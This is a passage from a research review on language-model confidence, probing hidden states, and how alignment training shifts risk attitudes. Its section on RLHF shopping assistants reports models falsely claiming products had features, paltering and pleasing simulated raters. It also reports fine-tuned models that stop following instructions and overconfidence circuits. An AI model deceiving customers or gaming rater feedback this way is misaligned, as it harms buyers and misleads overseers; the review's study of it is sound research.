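In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) worked back from the output to the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They studied Qwen2.5 3B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question, then rated its answer from 0 to 99.

To get a single number to trace, the researchers averaged the raw scores the model gave to high confidence ratings such as 85 and 90, then subtracted the average for low ratings such as 10 and 25. They then replaced the model's wrong answers with the right ones, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. For the search, they kept only the cases where this sharply lowered confidence.

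The search treats the network as a graph, with attention heads and feed-forward layers as nodes that pass signals along edges. For each edge, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the difference in the sending node's output between the two prompts by the confidence score's sensitivity to that signal, averaged over five points between the prompts. The product estimates the edge's contribution without a separate experiment on each of Qwen's 527,743 edges.

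Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, less than 0.6% of the total, cut the confidence score by 74% to 79% on the two open-ended question sets. In Qwen, the most important nodes were nearly all feed-forward layers in the last third of the network, and most of the top ten were the same on all three question sets. These important nodes overlapped little with the nodes that Zhao and colleagues identified as retrieving the answer.

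A control on one model and one question set, Qwen on PopQA, then tested whether the circuit responds to correctness. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the model had answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Example | Change in confidence score | Top-10 nodes shared with the original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
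| Right answer, other wording | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The model was confident in the answer it would have chosen itself, and confidence fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was right, wrong or absurd. The circuit raises confidence in the answer the model had committed to, almost regardless of whether that answer is correct. This adds to what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found about ownership. All the replacements here were in the assistant's turn, so the position of an answer cannot explain the drop.

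The researchers found this circuit by searching only cases where the right answer had lowered confidence, so they were bound to find components that do not raise confidence when the answer is right. A search of cases where the right answer had raised confidence found a different circuit, made up mostly of attention heads, that shared none of its top ten nodes with the first. Stated confidence as a whole may therefore respond to correctness more than the first circuit does.

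Weakening the circuit improved calibration. In Llama on PopQA, steering the top ten nodes away from overconfidence at a strength of 0.5 cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.063 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146. At a strength of 0.6, ECE fell further to 0.020, but the Brier score rose to 0.161, which suggests that the ratings had become less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models. They suspect that post-training strengthens the circuit, and say the next step is to compare checkpoints from successive training stages.

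### A forecasting model and its probe

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, applied a probe to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built for practical use. It reads news articles, predicts events and ends each forecast with a probability. Its developers trained it from Qwen3 8B using a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its forecasts were right 70% of the time when it stated a probability of about 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%.

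The researchers trained a probe to predict from the hidden states at layer 21 whether a forecast would prove correct. On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities.

The AUROC values are almost identical, so this result is not evidence that the hidden states contained a better ranking than the model's stated probabilities. The probe learned the true success rate from its training labels, but the stated probabilities were not fitted to those labels. Rescaling the stated probabilities with the same labels might have closed most of the calibration gap. On questions from Al Jazeera, a source outside the training data, the probe's ECE rose to 0.140, still below the 0.178 for stated probabilities.

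In two released GLM models from Zhipu AI, probes had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the stated probabilities. In some forecasts, the reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, which might have helped the probes. Excluding those forecasts raised the probes' AUROC advantage from 0.092 to 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air but lowered it from 0.099 to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the 95% interval includes zero (−0.006 to 0.111).

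Sarfati and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with a copy that they had trained further by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for answers and stated confidence. On competition maths problems, probes reached an AUROC of 0.894 before this training and 0.929 after it. The extra training therefore did not destroy the signal in the hidden states, though the researchers warn that the similarity is hard to interpret because the training data overlaps with the probe's data. When they used labels to rescale the trained copy's stated confidence, its ECE was 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

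### Training a model to state what its probe shows

Someone who can see only a model's text cannot use a probe. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to state the probe's estimate themselves. They used Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 8B, which both reason in writing before they answer.

Xi and colleagues first trained a probe on trivia questions, using the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning model then answered each training question 20 times, and the probe scored every attempt. They replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the final line and wherever it appeared in the reasoning. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 66, so the training text became "York, 66".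 A second model discarded texts whose wording clashed with the new number. The researchers then trained the base model on 10,000 of these texts with supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen, they gave the final confidence number extra weight in the loss.

The results for Qwen3 14B show the effect on trivia and, averaged, on three sets of factual questions that the training had not used:

| Stated confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
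|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, rescaled on trivia | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| SFT without replacing the numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| SFT on the share of attempts that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| SFT on the probe's score for each attempt | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| SFT on the probe's average for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

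SFT without new numbers changed little. That run also lacked the extra weight, but replacing the numbers without adding the weight still cut ECE on the other questions to 0.129, so the new numbers accounted for most of the improvement. Rescaling was enough on trivia but transferred poorly. Surprisingly, training on the share of right attempts produced a worse-calibrated model than training on the probe's score, even though the share was a more accurate label for the training questions. Xi and colleagues think this is because the probe's score depends only on information in the hidden state, which the new model can learn to use, whereas the share also contains variation that the model can only memorize.

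Starting from the reasoning model instead of the base model gave an ECE of 0.135 on the other questions, so the weights from earlier post-training did not prevent the repair. A probe was not essential either. ConfTuner, an existing method that trains the final confidence number directly with a version of the Brier score, reached an ECE of 0.125 and a higher AUROC of 0.815. But it changed only that number, which then often contradicted the confidence given in the reasoning.

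### Question difficulty and signals a model may not use

A probe trained to predict correctness can score well by recognizing hard questions, without any information about whether a particular answer is right. This applies fully to Miao and Ungar's probe because it makes its prediction before the model answers. Such a prediction can still be self-assessment if it reflects which questions that particular model finds hard. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models suggested that a small part of the signal reflects this.

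Xi and colleagues measured how much of their probe's success came from the question. The Qwen probe's AUROC was above 0.9 across trivia answers to all questions, but only 0.650 when comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Using the probe to pick the best of several answers worked about as well as taking the most common one. The probe also missed firm misconceptions, giving an average score of 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered.

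The forecasting probe may depend on an even simpler signal, which is whether the supplied articles contained the answer. Its AUROC was already about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer and only about 26% to 33% of the time when they did not, so a probe could predict correctness fairly well from that signal alone.

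*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, which holds difficulty constant. A probe gave the right answer the higher score in 71% of 237 pairs. A simple classifier that used only the words in the same stretch of text did so in 76%. Some signal therefore remained once difficulty was fixed, but it could also be detected from the text without access to hidden states.

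An estimate of difficulty may be enough for an agent deciding whether to attempt a task, but it helps much less in deciding whether a finished repair works.

A probe may also find information that the network ignores. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), steering along the direction of a difficulty probe changed the probe's output but not how long the model reasoned. Sarfati and colleagues found that when they altered the articles in a prompt, the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. One may influence the other, or both may only depend on the articles. Miao and Ungar steered along the direction for stated confidence, not the one for accuracy, so their results do not show whether the model uses its accuracy signal.

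Some studies have tracked such signals through post-training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that a probe fixed before reinforcement learning could still detect the truth in models that had come to give the same verdict every time. It also describes work by Shi and colleagues in which SFT damaged models' ability to say "I don't know", while a probe from the base model, applied unchanged, still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. This is what we would expect if training damages a model's ability to express information but leaves the information intact. But whether a question is answerable may depend more on the question than on the model.

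### Claims and beliefs before and after RLHF

Few of these experiments change the training itself. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without concern for whether it is true.

The models acted as shopping assistants. A customer could see the prices of three products and asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant could see the table of features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. Another language model judged whether the assistant had claimed that that product had the feature.

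| What the assistant's table showed | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

*Share of replies claiming that the product had the feature*

After RLHF, Llama 3 8B claimed the feature in about two thirds of the cases where its own table ruled it out. The association between the table and the claims, measured by Cramér's V (0 for none, 1 for perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

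To compare claims with beliefs, Liang and colleagues also put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the first token as its belief p. The claim y is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind "true" and "false" claims, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of "true" claims. An index of 0 means claims either follow beliefs exactly or invert them exactly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

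The index can also rise when claims still depend entirely on beliefs. Suppose a model has ten beliefs spaced evenly from 0.05 to 0.95 and claims "true" whenever its belief is above 0.5. The index is 0.13. If the model lowers its threshold to 0.1, it claims "true" for all but one statement, and the index rises to 0.48, even though the one statement it leaves out is still the one it believes least. An increase of 0.285 could therefore come from a lower threshold for making a claim, from real indifference, or from both.

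The belief in this experiment is also measured from the model's output, with a method close to P(True), rather than from its hidden states. After RLHF, two ways of questioning the same model gave diverging results. This is consistent with RLHF changing how the model converts its internal estimate into an answer, or how it selects what to say, but the experiment doesn't rule out a change in the estimate itself.

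RLHF also increased the share of replies that received the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to over 80%. Unsupported claims rose by 55.6%, paltering (using true statements to mislead) by 57.8%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague qualifiers by 26.8%. Paltering also became more harmful, with its estimated effect on the customer going from −0.49 to −0.89 on a scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and the best purchase scores 1. In scenarios unlike the training task, the four behaviours increased by only about 4% to 10%.

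The training setup helps to explain the size of the effect. The models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and compared conversations before learning how the purchase had turned out. At that point, the customers were pleased with an assistant that promised the feature. As training continued, their satisfaction rose and their real benefit fell below zero. When the simulated customers saw the outcome before giving feedback, the same kind of training raised both. RLHF's effect on these models' honesty therefore depended on what the raters knew when they gave feedback.

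## Mistral 7B fine-tuned to be harmless, helpful and honest

The shopping assistants made bolder claims after RLHF, but nobody tested how they chose between gambles. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) ran the most direct test so far of whether alignment training changes risk attitude. They fine-tuned models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, compared the models' choices under uncertainty before and after, and concluded that alignment makes models more risk-averse. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), which argues that overcautious health advice is dangerous, cites their work on how ethical alignment suppresses valuable risk-taking.

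The paper first circulated in 2024. The December 2025 revision uses a different main model and mostly different tasks, and some results changed as well.

### The training data and the four versions

The data came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Its alignment set has 58 items on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness and 61 on honesty. Each item pairs a user's question with a good answer and a bad one. If the user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the good answer is a refusal. According to the 2024 version, human raters judged 48 of the harmlessness items to be related to risk, and none of the helpfulness or honesty items.

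Ouyang, Yun and Zheng used SFT with the default settings of OpenPipe, a commercial fine-tuning service. They did not use a reward model or DPO. They trained one version of Mistral 7B on each of the three values, and a fourth, combined version on all 178 items.

The starting model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model from 2023. The paper calls it the base model, but it had already been instruction-tuned. The 2024 version started from OpenPipe's *mistral-ft-optimized-1227*, which it described as unaligned but which is a merge of four fine-tuned Mistral models. Both experiments therefore measure the effect of a little extra SFT on a post-trained model, not the effect of turning a text predictor into an assistant.

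To check that the training had worked, the researchers tested the models on held-out items. The starting model got 56% right on harmlessness, 50% on helpfulness and 47% on honesty, while the combined version got 100%, 95% and 100%. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the starting model may not have been able to handle the format. In the 2024 version, a model trained only on harmlessness also got 95% on honesty, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning how to do the test.

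### Choices before and after fine-tuning

The revised paper uses five tasks and repeats each 100 times per model. In the first, the model classifies itself as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. In the second, it rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

In the third task, the model has 10 dollars and can bet any part of it. It has a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount bet. The researchers repeated this with 100 and 1,000 dollars. In the fourth task, the model chooses one of six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs, from A (28 dollars either way) to F (2 or 70 dollars). In the fifth, it decides how much to put into a share index fund rather than a Treasury bond, given the average return and volatility of each.

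| Task | Starting model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk-averse" answers out of 100 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-rating, 0–10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Bet from $10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Bet from $100 | 58.75 | 39.02 | 49.35 | 52.70 | 0 |
| Bet from $1,000 | 587 | 321 | 569 | 539 | 0 |
| Menu choice, A = 1 to F = 6 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
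| Put into shares, 0–10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

Only the version trained on all three values was more cautious than the starting model on every task. The version trained only to be helpful answered that it was risk-averse every time, but it rated its willingness to take risks higher than the starting model did and put more into shares. The version trained only to be honest also put more into shares. The evidence that alignment in general makes this model cautious is therefore much weaker than the evidence that training on all three values does.

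The size of the shift on the direct question is also uncertain. In the fine-tuning comparison, 61% of the starting model's usable answers were "risk-loving" and none were "risk-neutral". In the paper's survey of 50 models, the same model's answers were 4% "risk-loving" and 54% "risk-neutral". Swapped labels in one of the two tables would explain most of this difference.

In the 2024 version, the combined model was also the most cautious. It called itself risk-averse in 98% of its answers, while 81% of the starting model's answers were "risk-loving". When the models bet on an even chance of doubling their stake or losing it, the average bet fell from $6.98 to $1.82 out of $10, from $54 to $31 out of $100, and from $265 to $138 out of $500. When they divided money between shares and Treasury notes, the portion in shares fell from 50% to 35% with market data from 2000 to 2024, and from 43% to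 4% with data from recessions only.

### Whether one utility function fits the choices

If fine-tuning had made the combined version more risk-averse in the economist's sense, one utility function should roughly account for its choices across tasks. A common choice is

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is 0 for a risk-neutral agent and rises with risk aversion. Square-root utility corresponds to γ = 0.5.

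Betting 1.05 dollars out of 10 implies a γ of about 0.6, if the agent considers only the money in the task. The combined version always chose option B (24 or 36 dollars) from the menu. B is best only if γ is between 1.16 and 3.46, and an agent with a γ of 0.6 would have chosen D (16 or 52 dollars).

The zeros at higher stakes are even harder to explain. Each dollar bet earns 0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67, or about 16 cents, on average. Any smooth utility function is almost straight over very small amounts, so an agent that accepts these odds should bet at least a little. To bet less than 50 cents out of $1,000, it would need a γ of about 119.

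The model could also have bet nothing because it believed the odds were worse than stated. A risk-neutral agent would bet everything if it believed the chance of winning was 33%, but nothing if it believed the chance was below 28.6%. The prompt states the odds, but the researchers did not check whether the models used them. The wording is also ambiguous. If "two and a half times the amount" includes the original stake, each dollar bet returns 82.5 cents on average, and even a risk-neutral agent should refuse. Or the model may have learned that an assistant does not gamble, and refused without weighing the payoffs.

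However, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports instilling a coherent risk attitude by fine-tuning a model on the choices that a chosen utility function implies, and then recovering that function from the model's new choices.

### Models told to be risk-loving

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng tested how easily a user could override the caution by telling each model in the system prompt that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent.

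| Model and task | Told risk-loving | Told risk-neutral | Told risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, bet from $10 | 8.76 | 7.16 | 1.78 |
| Harmless, bet from $10 | 9.00 | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| Honest, bet from $10 | 4.01 | 4.10 | 4.33 |
| Combined, bet from $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting model, put into shares | 7.23 | 4.32 | 3.56 |
| Combined, put into shares | 3.92 | 3.43 | 3.61 |
| Starting model, self-rating | 8.04 | 4.72 | 3.97 |
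| Combined, self-rating | 6.22 | 5.00 | 4.08 |

The Mistral 7B model fine-tuned to be harmless, helpful and honest bet nothing when told to be risk-loving, less than it had bet without any instruction. It also chose option B from the menu every time. The researchers conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias that prompts cannot easily override.

That describes the combined version but not the harmless one, which followed the instructions more closely than the starting model did. The honest version bet about 4 dollars whatever the instruction, so its bets were unresponsive rather than especially cautious.

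The prompt changed the combined version's self-rating, which rose from 4.08 when the model was told to be risk-averse to 6.22 when it was told to be risk-loving, but its bets stayed at zero. Fine-tuning seems to have left the model's description of itself easier to change than its choices.

### A change in risk attitude or a narrower set of answers

Training on a few short, well-behaved answers could also make a model settle on one reply to each kind of question, and that reply may happen to be cautious.

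The best evidence for this comes from the direct question. In the 2024 version, the harmless model answered "risk-neutral" all 180 times and the helpful model 179 times. In the revision, each answered "risk-averse" all 100 times. The revision used the same training data but a different starting model and different wording for the question. The models' stated attitude changed, but their answers were nearly unanimous in both versions. The 2024 harmless model also bet exactly 5 dollars in all 100 trials.

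The sampling method may exaggerate this agreement. The researchers ran open models at their default temperatures, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that assigns 90% probability to one of two answers gives that answer about 99% of the time. Recording the probability of each option would show how much the model itself had changed.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng report that fine-tuning hardly affected the models' general intelligence, and Mistral's score on IQ questions fell only from 29% to 25%. However, its score fell from 33% to 10% on riddles and from 70% to 17% on sentiment questions. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the drop in sentiment may have made the model more pessimistic. If so, some of its caution would come from its beliefs about outcomes rather than its attitude to risk. The lower sentiment score could also just mean that the model made more mistakes.

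The 2024 combined model put 35% into shares when given data from the whole period but only 4% when given data from recessions. It was therefore using the figures in the prompt, and a fixed reply cannot explain everything. In that task, at least, fine-tuning changed how the model responded to information about risk and return, although the experiment cannot show whether the cause was lower expected returns or greater risk aversion.

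### Forecasts from company earnings calls

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng also tested whether the caution carries over to practical work. They gave the models 9,348 transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019, in which managers discuss results with investors. For each section of a transcript, the model classified how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. "Increase substantially" scored 1, "increase" 0.5, "decrease" −0.5 and "decrease substantially" −1. "No change" and "no information is provided" both scored 0.

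| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Harmless | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Helpful | 0.043 | 0.051 |
| Honest | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Combined | 0.001 | 0.014 |

The researchers interpret the fall from 0.124 to 0.001 as excessive caution and warn that such models could lead companies to invest too little. But a score of 0 is not a cautious forecast. At least half of the combined version's transcript scores were exactly 0, as they would be if the model answered "no information is provided" almost every time. The models were also reporting managers' plans, not choosing between gambles. Counting "no information" answers separately from "no change" answers would help show why the scores fell.

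After controlling for company characteristics, each single-value version's scores, though lower, predicted actual spending two quarters later more reliably than the starting model's did (t-statistics of 2.8 to 4.2, against 1.7). Only the combined version's scores had no significant relationship with later spending.

The revision names a different starting model from the 2024 version, but it reports the same scores for all five models, to the third decimal place. These scores therefore probably come from the older models. If so, they do not show how the models in the revised risk tasks would read a transcript.

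### Four more models

The revision adds GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, each fine-tuned on all 178 items. Across the five models, those whose alignment scores rose more also became more cautious. A rise of 10 percentage points went with a bet $0.81 lower out of $10, a self-rating 0.45 points lower and an allocation to shares 0.26 points lower. The paper's headline claim that a 10% increase in ethics reduces risk appetite by 2% to 8% comes from these results.

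The regressions use more than 2,000 answers per task, but the alignment score changes only once for each model, so the slope depends on five points. Mistral had the largest gain in alignment score and one of the largest drops in risk-taking. GPT-4o started with scores above 90% and barely changed on either measure. This pattern would also appear if fine-tuning simply altered some models more than others. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 49% to 59% before fine-tuning, close to guessing, even though Meta had already aligned it. Its gain, like Mistral's, may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

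A control would be to fine-tune the same models on 178 question-and-answer pairs unrelated to ethics, with answers of similar length and tone. If those models also became cautious, the content of the alignment data would not be the cause. The experiment also cannot show how RLHF or DPO would affect risk attitudes. A reward model could score either bold or careful answers higher, and the fine-tuned model's attitude to risk might shift in the same direction.

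### Caution about gambles and confidence about answers

The combined version's caution can coexist with the finding that post-trained models are often overconfident, because the two concern different quantities. In the betting task, the prompt gives the chance of winning, which doesn't depend on the model's ability. Calibration tests concern the chance that the model's own answer is right, and the model gains or loses nothing by its choice.

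A model can be both risk-averse and overconfident in the same reply. One that answers "risk-averse" every time probably gives that answer a probability close to 1, which is as extreme as the probabilities Xie and colleagues found after GRPO. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng did not measure how training changed their models' calibration, so they have not shown that one round of training produces both effects.

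In practical work, an agent's increased confidence can offset its increased risk aversion. Suppose a coding agent can hand a task back for a sure value of 40, or submit its own repair for 100 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. A risk-neutral agent submits when it puts its chance of success above 40%. With square-root utility, the threshold is about 63%. If the true chance is 50%, a well-calibrated agent with square-root utility hands the task back. But if post-training has also raised its estimate to 90%, it submits the repair. A test using lotteries with stated odds would detect the agent's risk aversion but not its inflated estimate.

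## Models fine-tuned to take or avoid risks

Mistral 7B became more cautious as a side effect of training on harmless, helpful and honest answers. Other researchers have trained risk attitude directly, using examples of choices between risky and safe options. Because they set the target, they can measure how closely a model matches it and whether the change carries over to other kinds of questions.

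### A risk questionnaire for base and instruct models

Wang, Li and Chen started with the Grable and Lytton scale, a questionnaire of 13 multiple-choice items from personal finance. Each option has a score that the respondent doesn't see, and riskier options score higher. In one item, the options are $1,000 in cash (1 point), a 50% chance of $5,000 (2 points), a 25% chance of $10,000 (3 points) and a 5% chance of $100,000 (4 points). A total of 18 or less counts as low risk tolerance, 23 to 28 as average, and 33 or more as high.

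The models answered under a neutral prompt and under prompts that asked them to play an aggressive or a cautious investor:

| Model | Neutral | Aggressive role | Cautious role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

With the neutral prompt, the instruct versions scored 2.1 and 4.2 points lower than their base models. This may not mean they were more cautious, because a base model's score could partly reflect noise. A model that picked options at random would also score near the middle of the scale.

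The researchers call all these neutral scores risk-neutral, but a score that is average for people is not risk-neutral in the economist's sense. In the item above, the 5% chance of $100,000 is worth $5,000 on average, twice as much as the next best option, so a risk-neutral agent would take it and get the top score.

Post-training changed how strongly the models followed an instruction about risk more than it changed their default answers. The gap between scores in the aggressive and cautious roles grew from 10 to 27 points for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen.

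### Utility functions fitted to the models' choices

To describe the attitudes more precisely, Wang, Li and Chen had the models choose between thousands of pairs of lotteries with stated odds. They assumed that a model picks the riskier lottery with probability

P(risky) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (U(risky) − U(safe))))

where U is expected utility and s is the model's sensitivity to differences in utility. If the risky lottery is better by 1 unit, the model picks it 73% of the time at s = 1 but only 52% of the time at s = 0.1. When s is close to zero, the model chooses almost at random, and its choices reveal little about its utility function.

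The researchers fitted several families of utility function and tested how well each predicted choices left out of the fitting. When the lotteries had different expected values, the best function predicted 69.6% of the base Llama's choices and 93.9% of the instruct version's. When the expected values were equal, so that average payoff could not determine the choice, the best function predicted 63.9% and 83.0%. Random guessing would predict 50%. The instruct model's choices therefore fit a utility function much better, although the researchers used different prompt formats for base and instruct models, which could account for some of the gap.

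Post-training seems to have given the instruct Llama a definite risk aversion, whereas the base Llama had no clear attitude to risk. The instruct model's estimated risk aversion was 3.5, on the same scale as the γ that described Mistral's bets. An agent with that value would trade an even chance of $100 or $200 for a sure $123. The base model's estimate was 0.9, with a range from about 0 to 1.9. This is close to what the researchers had assumed before they saw any choices, so the base model's choices gave little evidence of any attitude to risk.

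The choice of utility family matters less than the reported fits suggest. Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed for decisions over time, fit the instruct Llama best, while the ordinary power function predicted only 55.8% of its choices. But for a single lottery, the two functions rank options in the same order when their risk aversion is equal, so the low figure is more likely due to a failure of the fitting procedure than to the power function being wrong.

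The results for Qwen are harder to use. The best function predicted 74.9% of the base model's choices and 82.7% of the instruct model's, but the two models' reported accuracies are identical for six of the seven families. This is probably an error in the table rather than a coincidence.

The paper's abstract also says that models aligned with RLHF fit utility functions poorly. The supporting results come from a maths model (73.7%) and a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (60.1%), so they do not isolate an effect of RLHF.

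### Training towards a chosen utility function

Wang, Li and Chen then reversed the procedure. They picked a utility function, used it to choose between the lotteries, and fine-tuned each model on the resulting single-letter answers. For DPO, the rejected answer was the other letter.

The targets included moderate risk aversion (γ = 1) and strong risk-seeking (γ = −5). An agent with γ = −5 would value a 50% chance of $100 at $89. Another target was prospect theory, a model of human choice in which losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

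| Model | γ = 1, SFT | γ = 1, DPO | γ = −5, SFT | γ = −5, DPO | Prospect theory, SFT | Prospect theory, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 80.1% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 97.6% | 79.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 83.4% | 92.2% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 85.2% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 86.4% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 86.0% | 88.6% | 94.1% | 97.8% | 87.1% | 88.9% |

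*Share of new choices that matched the target*

The target function generates some of these choices at random, so even predictions from the true function would match only 94% to 99.9% of them. DPO beat SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target that the researchers tried.

Some of DPO's advantage may come from producing more extreme probabilities rather than from learning the target better. Because the models sampled their answers, an SFT model with moderate probabilities would sometimes pick the less likely letter by chance, while a DPO model with more extreme probabilities rarely would.

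The accuracies also overstate how much of the target's attitude to risk the models learned. A mildly risk-averse target often prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, so an agent that always chose that lottery would match the target on many pairs. Still, training clearly improved accuracy, while showing the instruct models up to 40 of the target's choices in the prompt did not.

The trained attitude carried over only weakly to the Grable and Lytton questionnaire. DPO towards the risk-seeking target raised all six models' scores by 2.6 to 5.4 points, while training towards moderate risk aversion lowered them by at most 1.6 points. The risk-seeking target was more extreme, which may explain the difference. Risk-seeking training took the instruct Llama from 25.6 to 28.9, whereas asking it to play an aggressive investor took it to 42.2.

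In a second questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do various risky things and, separately, how risky those things seem. The researchers gave it to the Qwen base model and three DPO versions. The version trained to seek risk gave the highest ratings for willingness to take financial risks and the lowest for perceived risk. The models differed less on ethical, social, health and recreational risks.

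Every training question stated the odds, so the model could change its attitude to risk without changing its beliefs about danger. Yet after training it also rated risky activities as less risky. Either the training changed its estimates of risk as well as its choices, or the model answered both kinds of question from a general association with boldness.

### Self-descriptions after training on choices alone

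Questionnaires can also test whether a model describes an attitude it was never taught to describe. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in varied made-up scenarios, such as a choice between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed one. The training data didn't label either option as risky and included no statements about the model itself. The models could still report whether they were risky or safe.

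In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B. They trained one version to take the risky option and another to take the safe one. The safe version is a useful control because its training format is the same and only the choices differ. If any fine-tuning on lotteries made a model call itself risk-seeking, the safe version would do so too.

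They trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. An adapter at a single layer, around layer 22, worked as well as adapters at every layer. They measured the vector that this adapter added to the network at each of 40 tokens, half from a training question and half from a passage about the naval campaign that led to Trafalgar. The 40 vectors all lay along nearly the same line, so the adapter was pushing the hidden states along one direction even when the text had nothing to do with gambling.

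To see what the direction represented, they passed it through the model's output layer and listed the tokens that scored highest. For the safe version, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for "reduce" or "less" in several languages, along with "clarinet".

The researchers also replaced the adapter with a single vector, which they trained from scratch and added at the last token before the answer, without changing any weights. Self-descriptions were accurate at least as often with this vector as with the adapter.

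### The smallest change that produces a self-description

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest adapter that would work. An adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to

h = Wx + (α ÷ r) × B(Ax)

where x is the input, W holds the frozen weights, A and B are the trained weights, α is a fixed scale and r is the rank. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Ax is then one number, which measures how strongly the input matches a pattern, and the adapter adds that much of the vector B. Whatever the input, it can only push the output along one line.

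Researchers trained a rank-1 adapter on one layer of Gemma 2 9B Instruct to make the model choose risky options, then asked the model about its attitude to risk. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They also told the model that it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, and asked which way that was. In a third question, they asked it to rate its attitude from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). They count an answer as self-aware if it fits the trained behaviour.

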